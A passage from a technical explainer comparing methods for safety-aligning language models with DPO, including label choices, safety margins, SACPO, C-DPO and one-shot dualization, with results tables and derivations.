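Other researchers have changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* still limits the average cost but requires the trained model to meet that limit with high probability. This deals with uncertainty about the average, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole cost distributions. It requires "first-order stochastic dominance" over a reference policy, meaning that the trained policy must be no more likely than the reference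 to exceed any given cost. Under this rule, very safe answers cannot offset dangerous ones. But the guarantee is relative, so if the reference policy gives harmful answers half the time, a policy that does the same can still pass.

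## Plain DPO on safety data: what the choice of label does

Safe RLHF and RePO need a cost model and a reinforcement-learning loop. A much simpler option is to keep the DPO loss and change only which response in each pair counts as the winner. In one controlled comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, this change raised the harmless ratio from 38.6% to 76.82%.

### One starting model, three sets of labels

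Kim and colleagues ran that comparison to get baselines for SafeDPO. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the resulting SFT model as both the starting point and the reference model for three DPO runs. DPO-Helpful takes the more helpful response as the winner, and DPO-Harmless takes the safer one. DPO-SafeBetter uses the helpfulness labels but first deletes every pair whose winner is unsafe.

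All three runs, and SafeDPO itself, share one recipe, which is a sensible default for anyone repeating the experiment:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| β | 0.1 |
| Epochs | 3 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6, cosine schedule, 3% warm-up |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens |
| Batch size | 8 per GPU, no gradient accumulation |
| Weight decay | 0.05 |
| Numerical precision | bf16 |

The learning rate was a tenth of the one used for the SFT stage. If training used all 16 of the researchers' GPUs, each update covered 128 pairs, and the three epochs over about 27,000 pairs took roughly 630 updates.

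The unified reward and cost models then scored one response per test prompt:

| Model | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness score | Rescaled helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.49% | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| DPO-Helpful | 38.6% | −2.24 | 10.00 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 50.5% | −0.19 | 9.04 |
| DPO-Harmless | 76.82% | 3.21 | 1.04 |

The SFT row comes from the main results. The three DPO models' harmless ratios are about one point lower there than in this table, so differences of that size are not meaningful.

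DPO-Helpful is less safe than the model it started from, because pairs with an unsafe winner reward harmful answers. The drop is only about 7 points, probably because the safe reply won in many of the pairs that had one safe and one unsafe reply. Kim and colleagues note that annotators often marked a safe, constructive reply as more helpful, for example when a user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. The helpfulness labels therefore contain some safety information. Labels that rewarded literal compliance would probably have produced a more dangerous model.

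More surprisingly, DPO-SafeBetter still gives unsafe responses half the time, even though no pair in its training set has an unsafe winner. Deleting a pair with an unsafe winner stops training the model towards that response but adds no training towards a safe one. In the deleted pairs that had one safe and one unsafe response, annotators found the unsafe response more useful, so the model never trains on a safe response winning in those cases. The model keeps nearly all of the helpfulness score because the remaining pairs still reward helpful answers.

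With harmlessness labels, the safe response should win every mixed pair, including those that DPO-SafeBetter discards. This explains most of the jump to 76.82%. But the helpfulness score is barely above the SFT model's. When both responses are safe, the label favours the less harmful one, which is often the more cautious one, so the policy learns unnecessary caution. Its over-refusal rate was still only 4% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When both responses are unsafe, the loss still raises the probability of one relative to the other, which may be part of why 23% of the model's responses remain unsafe.

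### Adding a margin of 10

Kim and colleagues also added SafeDPO's safety margin to each baseline without changing the labels. Let $u$ be the scaled gap from the DPO loss, and let $h$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(u - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big).$$

If both responses have the same safety label, the extra term vanishes. If a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one, the loss becomes small only once the scaled gap $u$ reaches about Δ. At the start of training, when $u = 0$, a margin of 10 raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to almost exactly 1. The weight stays near 1 until $u$ approaches 10, which at β = 0.1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by nearly 100.

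On a mixed pair with an unsafe winner, the margin's sign flips, so the loss starts close to zero and the initial gradient weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.00005. A margin of 10 therefore doubles the initial weight of mixed pairs with a safe winner and nearly removes those with an unsafe winner.

| Labels | Harmless ratio, Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
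| DPO-Helpful | 38.6% | 43.75% | 49.5% | 51.63% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 50.5% | 56% | 60.5% | 62.13% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| DPO-Harmless | 76.82% | 86.25% | 90.13% | 93.88% | 1.04 | 3.43 |

At Δ = 10, DPO-Helpful and DPO-SafeBetter train on almost the same data. The margin stops DPO-Helpful from learning from mixed pairs in which the unsafe response wins, and DPO-SafeBetter never had those pairs. The remaining difference is that only DPO-Helpful uses pairs with two unsafe responses. DPO-SafeBetter is 10.5 points safer, so training on helpfulness preferences between two unsafe responses seems to lower safety by about that much.

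Kim and colleagues call the gains from the margin modest and conclude that the margin cannot replace SafeDPO's treatment of the data. That is fair for the two models with helpfulness labels, but it understates the result for DPO-Harmless, which gains 17 points of safety and also becomes more helpful. The rise in helpfulness probably comes from the shift in weight towards mixed pairs, which reduces the influence of pairs in which both responses are safe and the label rewards caution.

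In the main results, which use the same scoring models, Safe RLHF has a harmless ratio of 88.97% and a helpfulness score of 4.23. SACPO has 89.60% and 2.80, and SafeDPO has 96.87% and 4.61. Plain DPO with harmlessness labels and one added constant is therefore safer than Safe RLHF and SACPO, which were both designed for safety, and comes within 3 percentage points of SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues report repeated training runs only for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, DPO trained on helpfulness labels is a very weak baseline for judging a new method.

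### When the safer response is also harmful

A harmlessness comparison labels the safer of two responses as the winner, even if both are unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It classified 82.2% of the winning responses as unsafe.

That figure is hard to reconcile with human labels on related data. In the first round of Safe RLHF, annotators judged both responses unsafe in 44% of pairs, and the safer response should be unsafe only in those pairs. GPT-4o-mini may have applied a stricter standard, or the pairs may come from a more harmful part of the dataset. Kumar and colleagues also call the labels "effectively inverted", which goes too far, since the less harmful answer is still preferred to the more harmful one. But anyone who takes "chosen" to mean "safe" will train on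 many chosen responses that are harmful.

They found the opposite problem in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic, where 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe because many had been rejected for being less helpful. To fix both datasets, they kept only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. This gives DPO a clean safety signal but removes every pair from which the model could learn which of two safe answers is better.

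### DPO against PPO on the same preferences

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on the Safe RLHF data. At the time, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while companies relied on PPO. They merged the helpfulness and safety comparisons with a fixed rule: if both responses are safe, the more helpful one wins, and otherwise the safer one wins. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca examples, then trained it with each method. They scored the results with the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models, which were not used in training.

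| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca data | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without both-unsafe pairs | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, without both-safe pairs either | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
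| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Removing the both-unsafe pairs raised safety by 9 points and made the model much more helpful. The safety gain is close to the 10.5 points that Kim and colleagues' margin experiment implies, even though the two teams ranked those pairs by different criteria. The remaining pairs were mixed pairs with a safe winner and both-safe pairs ranked by helpfulness, which is what SafeDPO later trained on before adding its margin. Removing the both-safe pairs too raised safety by another 15 points, but helpfulness collapsed.

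Xu and colleagues used this last model, trained only on mixed pairs, in their main comparison with PPO, so its low helpfulness is partly a result of their filtering. The 80.8% model was more helpful than PPO trained from the Alpaca model, but far less safe. No version of DPO in the experiment matched PPO on both helpfulness and safety.

They blame distribution shift, meaning a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model would write. They start with an example that has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces A and B with probability one half each and never produces C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B has zero probability, regardless of C's probability, so a policy that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the loss. The KL penalty in RLHF rules this policy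 out because the reference model never produces C.

This is a limiting case, because real language models give every response some probability, but the underlying weakness still applies to them. When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, the lost probability must go to other text, which may be outside the dataset. PPO applies its KL penalty to the responses the policy writes, including any outside the dataset. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

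Their evidence from the language models is weaker. DPO's result improved by 16 points when it followed further SFT on safe responses from the dataset, which they attribute to a better match between model and data. But imitating safe responses can by itself make a model safer. Their benchmark results list a Llama 2 SFT model at 52.1% safe, about 10 points above the Alpaca version. If that is the model with the extra SFT, much of the gain was present before DPO began.

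Iterative DPO is a better test. The SFT model generated new responses, a learned reward model chose the preferred ones, and each round used the previous round's policy as its reference. Safety reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. DPO's loss can therefore produce a very safe model when the data comes from the model itself, but this brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

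Later results suggest that the 2024 ranking of the two algorithms may not hold in general. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, DPO-Harmless with a margin, trained only on a fixed dataset, was safer than their PPO-based Safe RLHF. Its reference model had already been fine-tuned on that dataset, which is the kind of remedy Xu and colleagues recommend. Kumar and colleagues obtained part of the benefit of iteration without new responses. They sorted fixed pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages and reset the reference model to the current policy between stages. Averaged over three model families and three seeds, this reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar test sets by 13.6 percentage points. Each reset also lets the policy move further from the original model at the same β, so some of the gain may come from weaker regularisation.

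### DPO for safety in released open models

Developers of open models have largely followed the advice to use the model's own responses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes adding responses sampled from development versions of the model to its DPO data. For safety, the practice has the added benefit of letting the developer choose what a refusal sounds like.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of refusals for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The preferred response in each pair was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer in both cases. They found that the human-written refusals raised the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills, and they adopted the self-written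 ones. They trained for one epoch on more than 100,000 pairs covering safety, writing and instruction following, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity. They argue that the SFT model assigns low probability to the human-written refusals, so DPO has to distort the model more to make it prefer them. Their example, a request for how to create a computer virus, suggests another cause. The human-written refusal just apologises and invites another question, which would fit any prompt, while the self-written one explains what viruses do and suggests ways to protect a computer. A model could easily learn to give the generic reply to everything. The report has no safety or over-refusal scores that would test these explanations, and its in-house test of the chat model covers only instruction following, knowledge, open questions, writing and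 mathematics.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports safety scores after each stage of training. Its DPO data for the Instruct model contains 259,922 prompts, of which 26,671 (about 10%) are safety prompts from the collections CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. For many pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the winning response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one writes the losing response, on the theory that a clear gap in quality is what makes a pair useful. For others, a GPT judge ranks the responses. The winner is not chosen by a safety label in any of the pairs.

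| Average safety score | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO barely changed safety scores in the 7B models and lowered them by 3 points in the 32B model, while it substantially improved mathematics and chat scores. The Instruct models had already been trained on about 110,000 safety prompts during SFT, which left less room for improvement. The labels may also matter, though *Olmo 3* doesn't test this. If the large model answers a harmful request competently and the small one answers it badly, the pair rewards the harmful answer that is more competent, just as a pair with an unsafe winner does in DPO-Helpful.

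*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, builds pairs more carefully. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a pair only if the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. The refusal is labelled as the preferred response. Both responses in each mixed pair are therefore in the model's own words, but a model that always complies would produce no such pairs.

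DPO can also fail to teach refusal when the model writes its own training pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. One attempt used pairs that the model had generated itself, with β = 0.1. Training accuracy was close to 100% and the margin between winners and losers reached 1.0, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts outside the training set.

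The loss allows this. At β = 0.1, a scaled gap of 1.0 means that the odds of the refusal against one particular harmful answer have risen about 22,000-fold. If the refusal started out a billion times less likely than that answer, the model will still comply. The model can also lower the probability of the one harmful answer in the dataset and write a different one, like response C in Xu and colleagues' example. Sixteen prompts and a 1-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for general claims about DPO, but they do show that checking training accuracy is no substitute for reading the model's outputs.

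## Weighing helpfulness against average harm: SACPO, C-DPO and one-shot alignment

With plain DPO, the choice of labels determines how much helpfulness the model trades for safety. Safe RLHF controls this trade-off explicitly with a multiplier, λ, but adjusts λ inside a reinforcement-learning loop. SACPO, C-DPO and one-shot alignment, all from 2024, keep Safe RLHF's limit on average harm and replace the reinforcement learning with DPO.

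They can do this because, once λ is fixed, maximising reward while penalising cost is the same as maximising one combined score, $r - \lambda c$. The derivation of DPO works for any reward, so the best policy for this score is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit, the solution of the constrained problem is $\pi_\lambda$ for some value of λ. In practice, the right λ is unknown, and the annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for harm but never for the combined score.

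Suppose a dangerous prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time. The harmful answer has reward 2 and cost +3, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal under $\pi_\lambda$ are $e^{2-4\lambda}$. The policy therefore gives the harmful answer 88% of the time at λ = 0 and 12% at λ = 1.

### SACPO: two runs of DPO in sequence

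Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid the need for combined labels by splitting the formula in two. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big).$$

The reference model multiplied by the first factor is, after normalisation, the best policy for helpfulness alone. Call it $\pi_r$. Substituting it gives

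$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big), \qquad Y(x) = \frac{Z_\lambda(x)}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r$ is the normalising constant of $\pi_r$. This has the same form as the solution of an ordinary RLHF problem, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $-c$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the strength. The usual DPO steps then apply. The constant $Y(x)$ cancels between the two responses in a pair, which leaves this loss for the second stage:

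$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_r(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_r(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

where the winner $y_w$ is the safer response.

SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization) thus runs DPO on helpfulness preferences, freezes the result as the new reference model, and runs DPO again on harmlessness preferences. A larger λ makes $\beta/\lambda$ smaller, which lets the second stage move further from the helpful policy. In the two-response example, the first stage raises the odds of the harmful answer from 1 to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The second stage multiplies those odds by $e^{-4\lambda}$, which brings them down to 0.14 at λ = 1.

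This procedure needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. The helpfulness and safety datasets can have different prompts, and a developer can start from an open model already trained to be helpful. Either stage can also use Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. In theory, the safety stage can come first, because multiplication gives the same result in either order.

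The equality is exact only if the first stage reaches its optimum. In practice, the second stage uses the helpful policy as its reference model but trains on responses that other models wrote. Xu and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for DPO's weak results. SACPO also leaves the choice of λ to the experimenter, who trains a model for each candidate value of $\beta/\lambda$ and compares the results.

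### P-SACPO: averaging the weights of two models

Training a new model for every candidate λ takes a lot of compute. P-SACPO, the "practical" version, needs only the helpful model from the first stage and a second-stage model trained with a deliberately large multiplier $\bar\lambda$. It averages the two models' weights, giving a share $q$ to the safer model and $1-q$ to the helpful one.

The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ shows why something like this should work. Apart from the normalising constant, $\log \pi_\lambda$ is a straight line in λ, so the ideal policies satisfy

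$$\pi_{q\bar\lambda}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)^{1-q}\;\pi_{\bar\lambda}(y|x)^{q}.$$

In the example, the odds of the harmful answer are 7.4 at λ = 0 and 0.0025 at λ = 2. Their geometric mean is 0.14, which equals the odds at λ = 1. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging log-probabilities, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Wachi and colleagues therefore rely on earlier findings that weight averaging works well for models fine-tuned from the same base. An experimenter still has to test several values of $q$ to meet a particular cost limit, but can do so by generating new responses without further training.

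### What the theoretical bounds assume

Wachi and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the ideal one, both in the objective and in meeting the cost limit. They assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of a shared set of features, that the weights in these functions have length at most $B$, and that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. The shortfall can then grow exponentially with

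$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big[\alpha\,(U_r + \lambda^* U_s) + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B\Big].$$

$U_r$ and $U_s$ measure how poorly the helpfulness and safety data cover a given response, $\lambda^*$ is the correct multiplier, $\hat\lambda$ is the one used, and α depends on the required confidence.

At β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 inside the brackets gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The bounds are therefore far too loose to certify a real model, though they show that sparse data, a poorly chosen multiplier and a small β make errors worse. Their safety guarantee also covers only the average score.

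### SACPO against Safe RLHF

Wachi and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and used the roughly 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test, and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues had judged both qualities on dangerous prompts. Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts for each because, in early trials, their safety-only DPO model and Beaver-v2 received higher helpfulness ratings than they thought the answers deserved.

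When the second stage used DPO for safety, SACPO beat the Safe RLHF models on both helpfulness and safety, whether the first stage used DPO or KTO. The safety stage greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness. Varying $\beta/\lambda$ gave a range of trade-offs between the two. Using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse, and the researchers did not establish why.

Reversing the order of the stages usually gave comparable models, as the theory predicts, but at $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$ the results differed noticeably. P-SACPO merged the helpful model with one trained at $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$ (a multiplier of 10), with $q$ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It did better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety, which supports training the safety model from the helpful one before merging.

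SACPO's wins over Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 are impressive, because those models had further rounds of human data that SACPO lacked. But the tests are small. With 83 prompts, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

Later tests by other teams are less favourable to SACPO. Peng and colleagues found it less safe than Safe RLHF, while Kim and colleagues found it about as safe but less helpful. But their helpfulness scores come from dangerous prompts, so they do not contradict the GPT-4 results on harmless ones.

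Kim and colleagues also tested both released models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and a set of harmless ones. GPT-5.1 judged 86% of SACPO's answers to the unsafe prompts harmless, compared with 84.5% for each of P-SACPO and Safe RLHF. SACPO refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts, P-SACPO 1.2% and Safe RLHF 3.2%. The fairest summary of SACPO's advantage may be that, without reinforcement learning, it balanced avoiding harmful answers against refusing harmless prompts about as well as Safe RLHF did on this test.

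### Harm categories that alignment leaves exposed

An average over prompts can hide an entire topic on which the model remains unsafe. The SACPO team returned to this problem a year later in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025). They tested the Safe RLHF and SACPO models on 68 prompts from each of 66 harm categories in SALAD-Bench, a collection of dangerous prompts, and labelled the answers with two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3.

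The models had become safer overall but remained weak in some categories, especially adult content. Only Beaver-v2 was sufficiently safe across all topics, and it was less helpful than the model it started from. The earlier GPT-4 tests would not reveal such gaps because they compared new models with Alpaca-7B, a weak model that an unsafe model can beat in nearly every comparison.

The weakness was also hard to predict. The starting model was not especially bad at handling adult content, and the training data had about as many examples of it as of other categories, with no obvious drop in quality. Tran and colleagues then tried three ways to fix it within SACPO:

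| Change | Effect on adult-content safety | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller $\beta/\lambda$ | Large improvement | Helpfulness often fell, sometimes sharply |
| Longer safety training | Some improvement, then a plateau | Helpfulness often fell |
| Removing suspect pairs | Clear improvement at the same settings | No consistent gain in the trade-off |

Combining a very small $\beta/\lambda$ with long training sometimes produced corrupted text. The data-cleaning experiment removed pairs whose rejected response MD-Judge rated as clearly safer than the chosen one. Removing these pairs, only 577 of 26,872, improved safety, which shows how much influence a few contradictory labels can have. But other settings could reach roughly the same combinations of safety and helpfulness with the full data.

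Their remedy for the loss of helpfulness is Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference (TSDI). They gave safety-trained models prompts made of random tokens and found that words that begin a refusal had become more likely, even though the prompts contained nothing to refuse. TSDI estimates this bias for each position in the response and subtracts it from the model's token scores during generation, so it needs access to those scores but no further training. In their experiments, TSDI made the models more helpful while keeping them safe. A developer could therefore train harder against a weak category and recover some of the lost helpfulness afterwards, but TSDI does not teach the model to handle that category.

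### C-DPO: relabelling the pairs in every round

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the labelling problem by using public reward and cost models to score every response in the training data once, before training begins. For any λ, they can then use these scores to label the response with the higher value of $r - \lambda c$ in each pair as the winner.

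Suppose a harmful answer has reward 4 and cost +5, and a refusal has reward 1 and cost −3. At λ = 0.3 their combined scores are 2.5 and 1.9, so the harmful answer is preferred. At λ = 0.4 the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, so the refusal is preferred. The preference label changes at λ = 0.375. C-DPO (constrained DPO) becomes DPO on helpfulness when λ = 0 and DPO on harmlessness when λ is very large, so it covers the range between the two baselines in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

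Each round of C-DPO has four steps:

1. Relabel all pairs with the current λ.
2. Train a policy on them with DPO.
3. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and measure their average cost.
4. Raise λ if the average is above the limit, or lower it if it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\big(\bar c - \hat C\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the measured average cost and $\hat C$ is the limit. With a limit of 0 and α = 0.04, an average cost of −2.5 lowers λ from 0.5 to 0.4. At the end, the algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. In the experiment, λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4.

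Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the new labels finds the best policy for $r - \lambda c$, but the proof assumes that there is enough data and that labels are drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the example at λ = 0.4, the refusal should win only 55% of the time, because the scores are nearly equal. The implementation always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, so it treats a near tie like a decisive win. The trained policy can therefore differ from $\pi_\lambda$ even with unlimited data.

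The C-DPO experiments used a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BeaverTails, with five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The averages and the spread of the costs come from the paper. The last column is a rough calculation added here, which treats the spread as a standard deviation and assumes that costs follow a normal distribution.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs | Implied share of unsafe responses |
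|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues call the model with λ = 0.4 the best policy because it has the highest reward among those that meet the limit of zero. By the rough calculation, about half of its responses are still unsafe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives more harmful responses than the λ = 1 model. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it explained how to choose a route and hide the goods, while the λ = 1 model described how to import goods legally. C-DPO met its constraint, so fixing this would require a lower limit or a different constraint rather than a better optimiser.

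The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven. Beaver-v1 started from a different model, and its average cost was far below the limit, so it lost more helpfulness than the limit required. The λ = 1 model is closer to Beaver-v1 in safety and has a clearly higher reward. However, C-DPO's training labels and test scores came from the same reward and cost models, so some of its advantage may come from errors in those models. Each round of C-DPO fits on one 40-gigabyte GPU, but finding λ can take many rounds of DPO.

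### One-shot alignment: finding λ before training

C-DPO trains a new policy each time it changes λ to estimate that policy's average cost. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that samples from the reference model are enough to estimate this cost. The language model then needs only one round of training, which is why the method is called "one-shot".

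Start with the penalised objective for a fixed λ:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r - \lambda(c - \hat C)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the ordinary RLHF objective with $r - \lambda(c - \hat C)$ as the reward. The derivation of DPO showed that such an objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus a KL term that the best policy reduces to zero. Its maximum value is therefore the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$ over prompts. As a function of λ, this maximum is called the dual function:

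$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r - \lambda(c - \hat C)}{\beta}\Big)\right].$$

The right-hand side uses the reference model, the reward and the cost, but no trained policy. DPO was designed to avoid calculating $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. Huang and colleagues estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model, which is practical because they need to find only one number, λ.

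Minimising $D$ gives the right λ because its slope is

$$D'(\lambda) = \hat C - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[c(x,y)\big].$$

The slope is negative when the average cost of the best policy for λ is above the limit, and positive when it is below. At the minimum, the average cost equals the limit, unless the slope is already positive at λ = 0. In that case, the purely helpful policy meets the limit and no penalty is needed. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Its curvature is the variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so the minimum is well defined as long as responses to the same prompt differ in cost.

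For the two-response example with a limit of zero, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \log\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2-3\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\lambda}\Big).$$

| λ | Share of harmful answers | Average cost | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.52 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.775 | 25% | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 12% | −0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.2% | −0.99 | 1.31 |

The dual function reaches its minimum at λ ≈ 0.775, where the average cost is zero. One answer in four is still harmful at this λ, because three refusals (cost −1 each) offset one dangerous answer (cost +3). Minimising the dual function gives the best λ for the relaxed constraint, but that constraint limits only the average cost and so allows this offsetting.

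For a real model, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all. For a given λ, they weight the responses to each prompt in proportion to $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ and use the weighted average cost to estimate the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$. They can then adjust λ in small steps without changing the scores, and reuse the same scores for another limit or another β.

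Sampling is less reliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response with a slightly higher score gets a much larger weight, so the estimate for each prompt is often close to the cost of the highest-scoring response among the 128. If the sample contains no very safe response, the calculation compensates by raising λ. Huang and colleagues found that λ was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. About 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large required improvements.

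### MoCAN with scoring models, PeCAN with preferences

Huang and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. The model-based one, MoCAN, uses version 1.0 of the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models to find λ. It then labels training pairs by the combined score and runs DPO once. Unlike C-DPO, it draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so a response that scores only slightly higher is sometimes labelled as the worse one.

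PeCAN, the preference-based one, works without separate reward and cost models. It first trains two policies with DPO, $\pi_h$ on helpfulness preferences and $\pi_s$ on safety preferences. The log-ratios of these policies then take the place of reward and negative cost, and a third run of DPO trains the final policy on pairs labelled by

$$s_\lambda(x,y) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_h(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_s(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

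A DPO-trained policy determines a score only up to a constant for each prompt, so the scores have no fixed zero to separate safe from unsafe. Huang and colleagues therefore require the policy's average safety to exceed the reference model's by at least a chosen amount, $b$. The unknown constants cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. When safety is measured by cost, this requirement is equivalent to limiting the average cost to $\hat C$, where $\hat C$ is the reference model's average cost minus $b$.

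They trained both methods from Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. For MoCAN, the table of scores predicted these reductions in average cost:

| λ | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 |
| 2.0 | 5.39 |

At λ = 0.1 the average cost is expected to rise, because optimising for helpfulness raises it more than the small penalty lowers it. A λ of about 0.35 is just large enough to keep the policy as safe as the original model. The trained models came close to these predictions when the same version 1.0 cost model scored their test responses.

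GPT-4-turbo also compared the models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B. For any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested, including Beaver-v1 and plain DPO. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scoring by the first two policies. Each training run took about 15 hours on one 48-gigabyte GPU, and PeCAN has to train three policies. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, but they extrapolated this from another team's runs.

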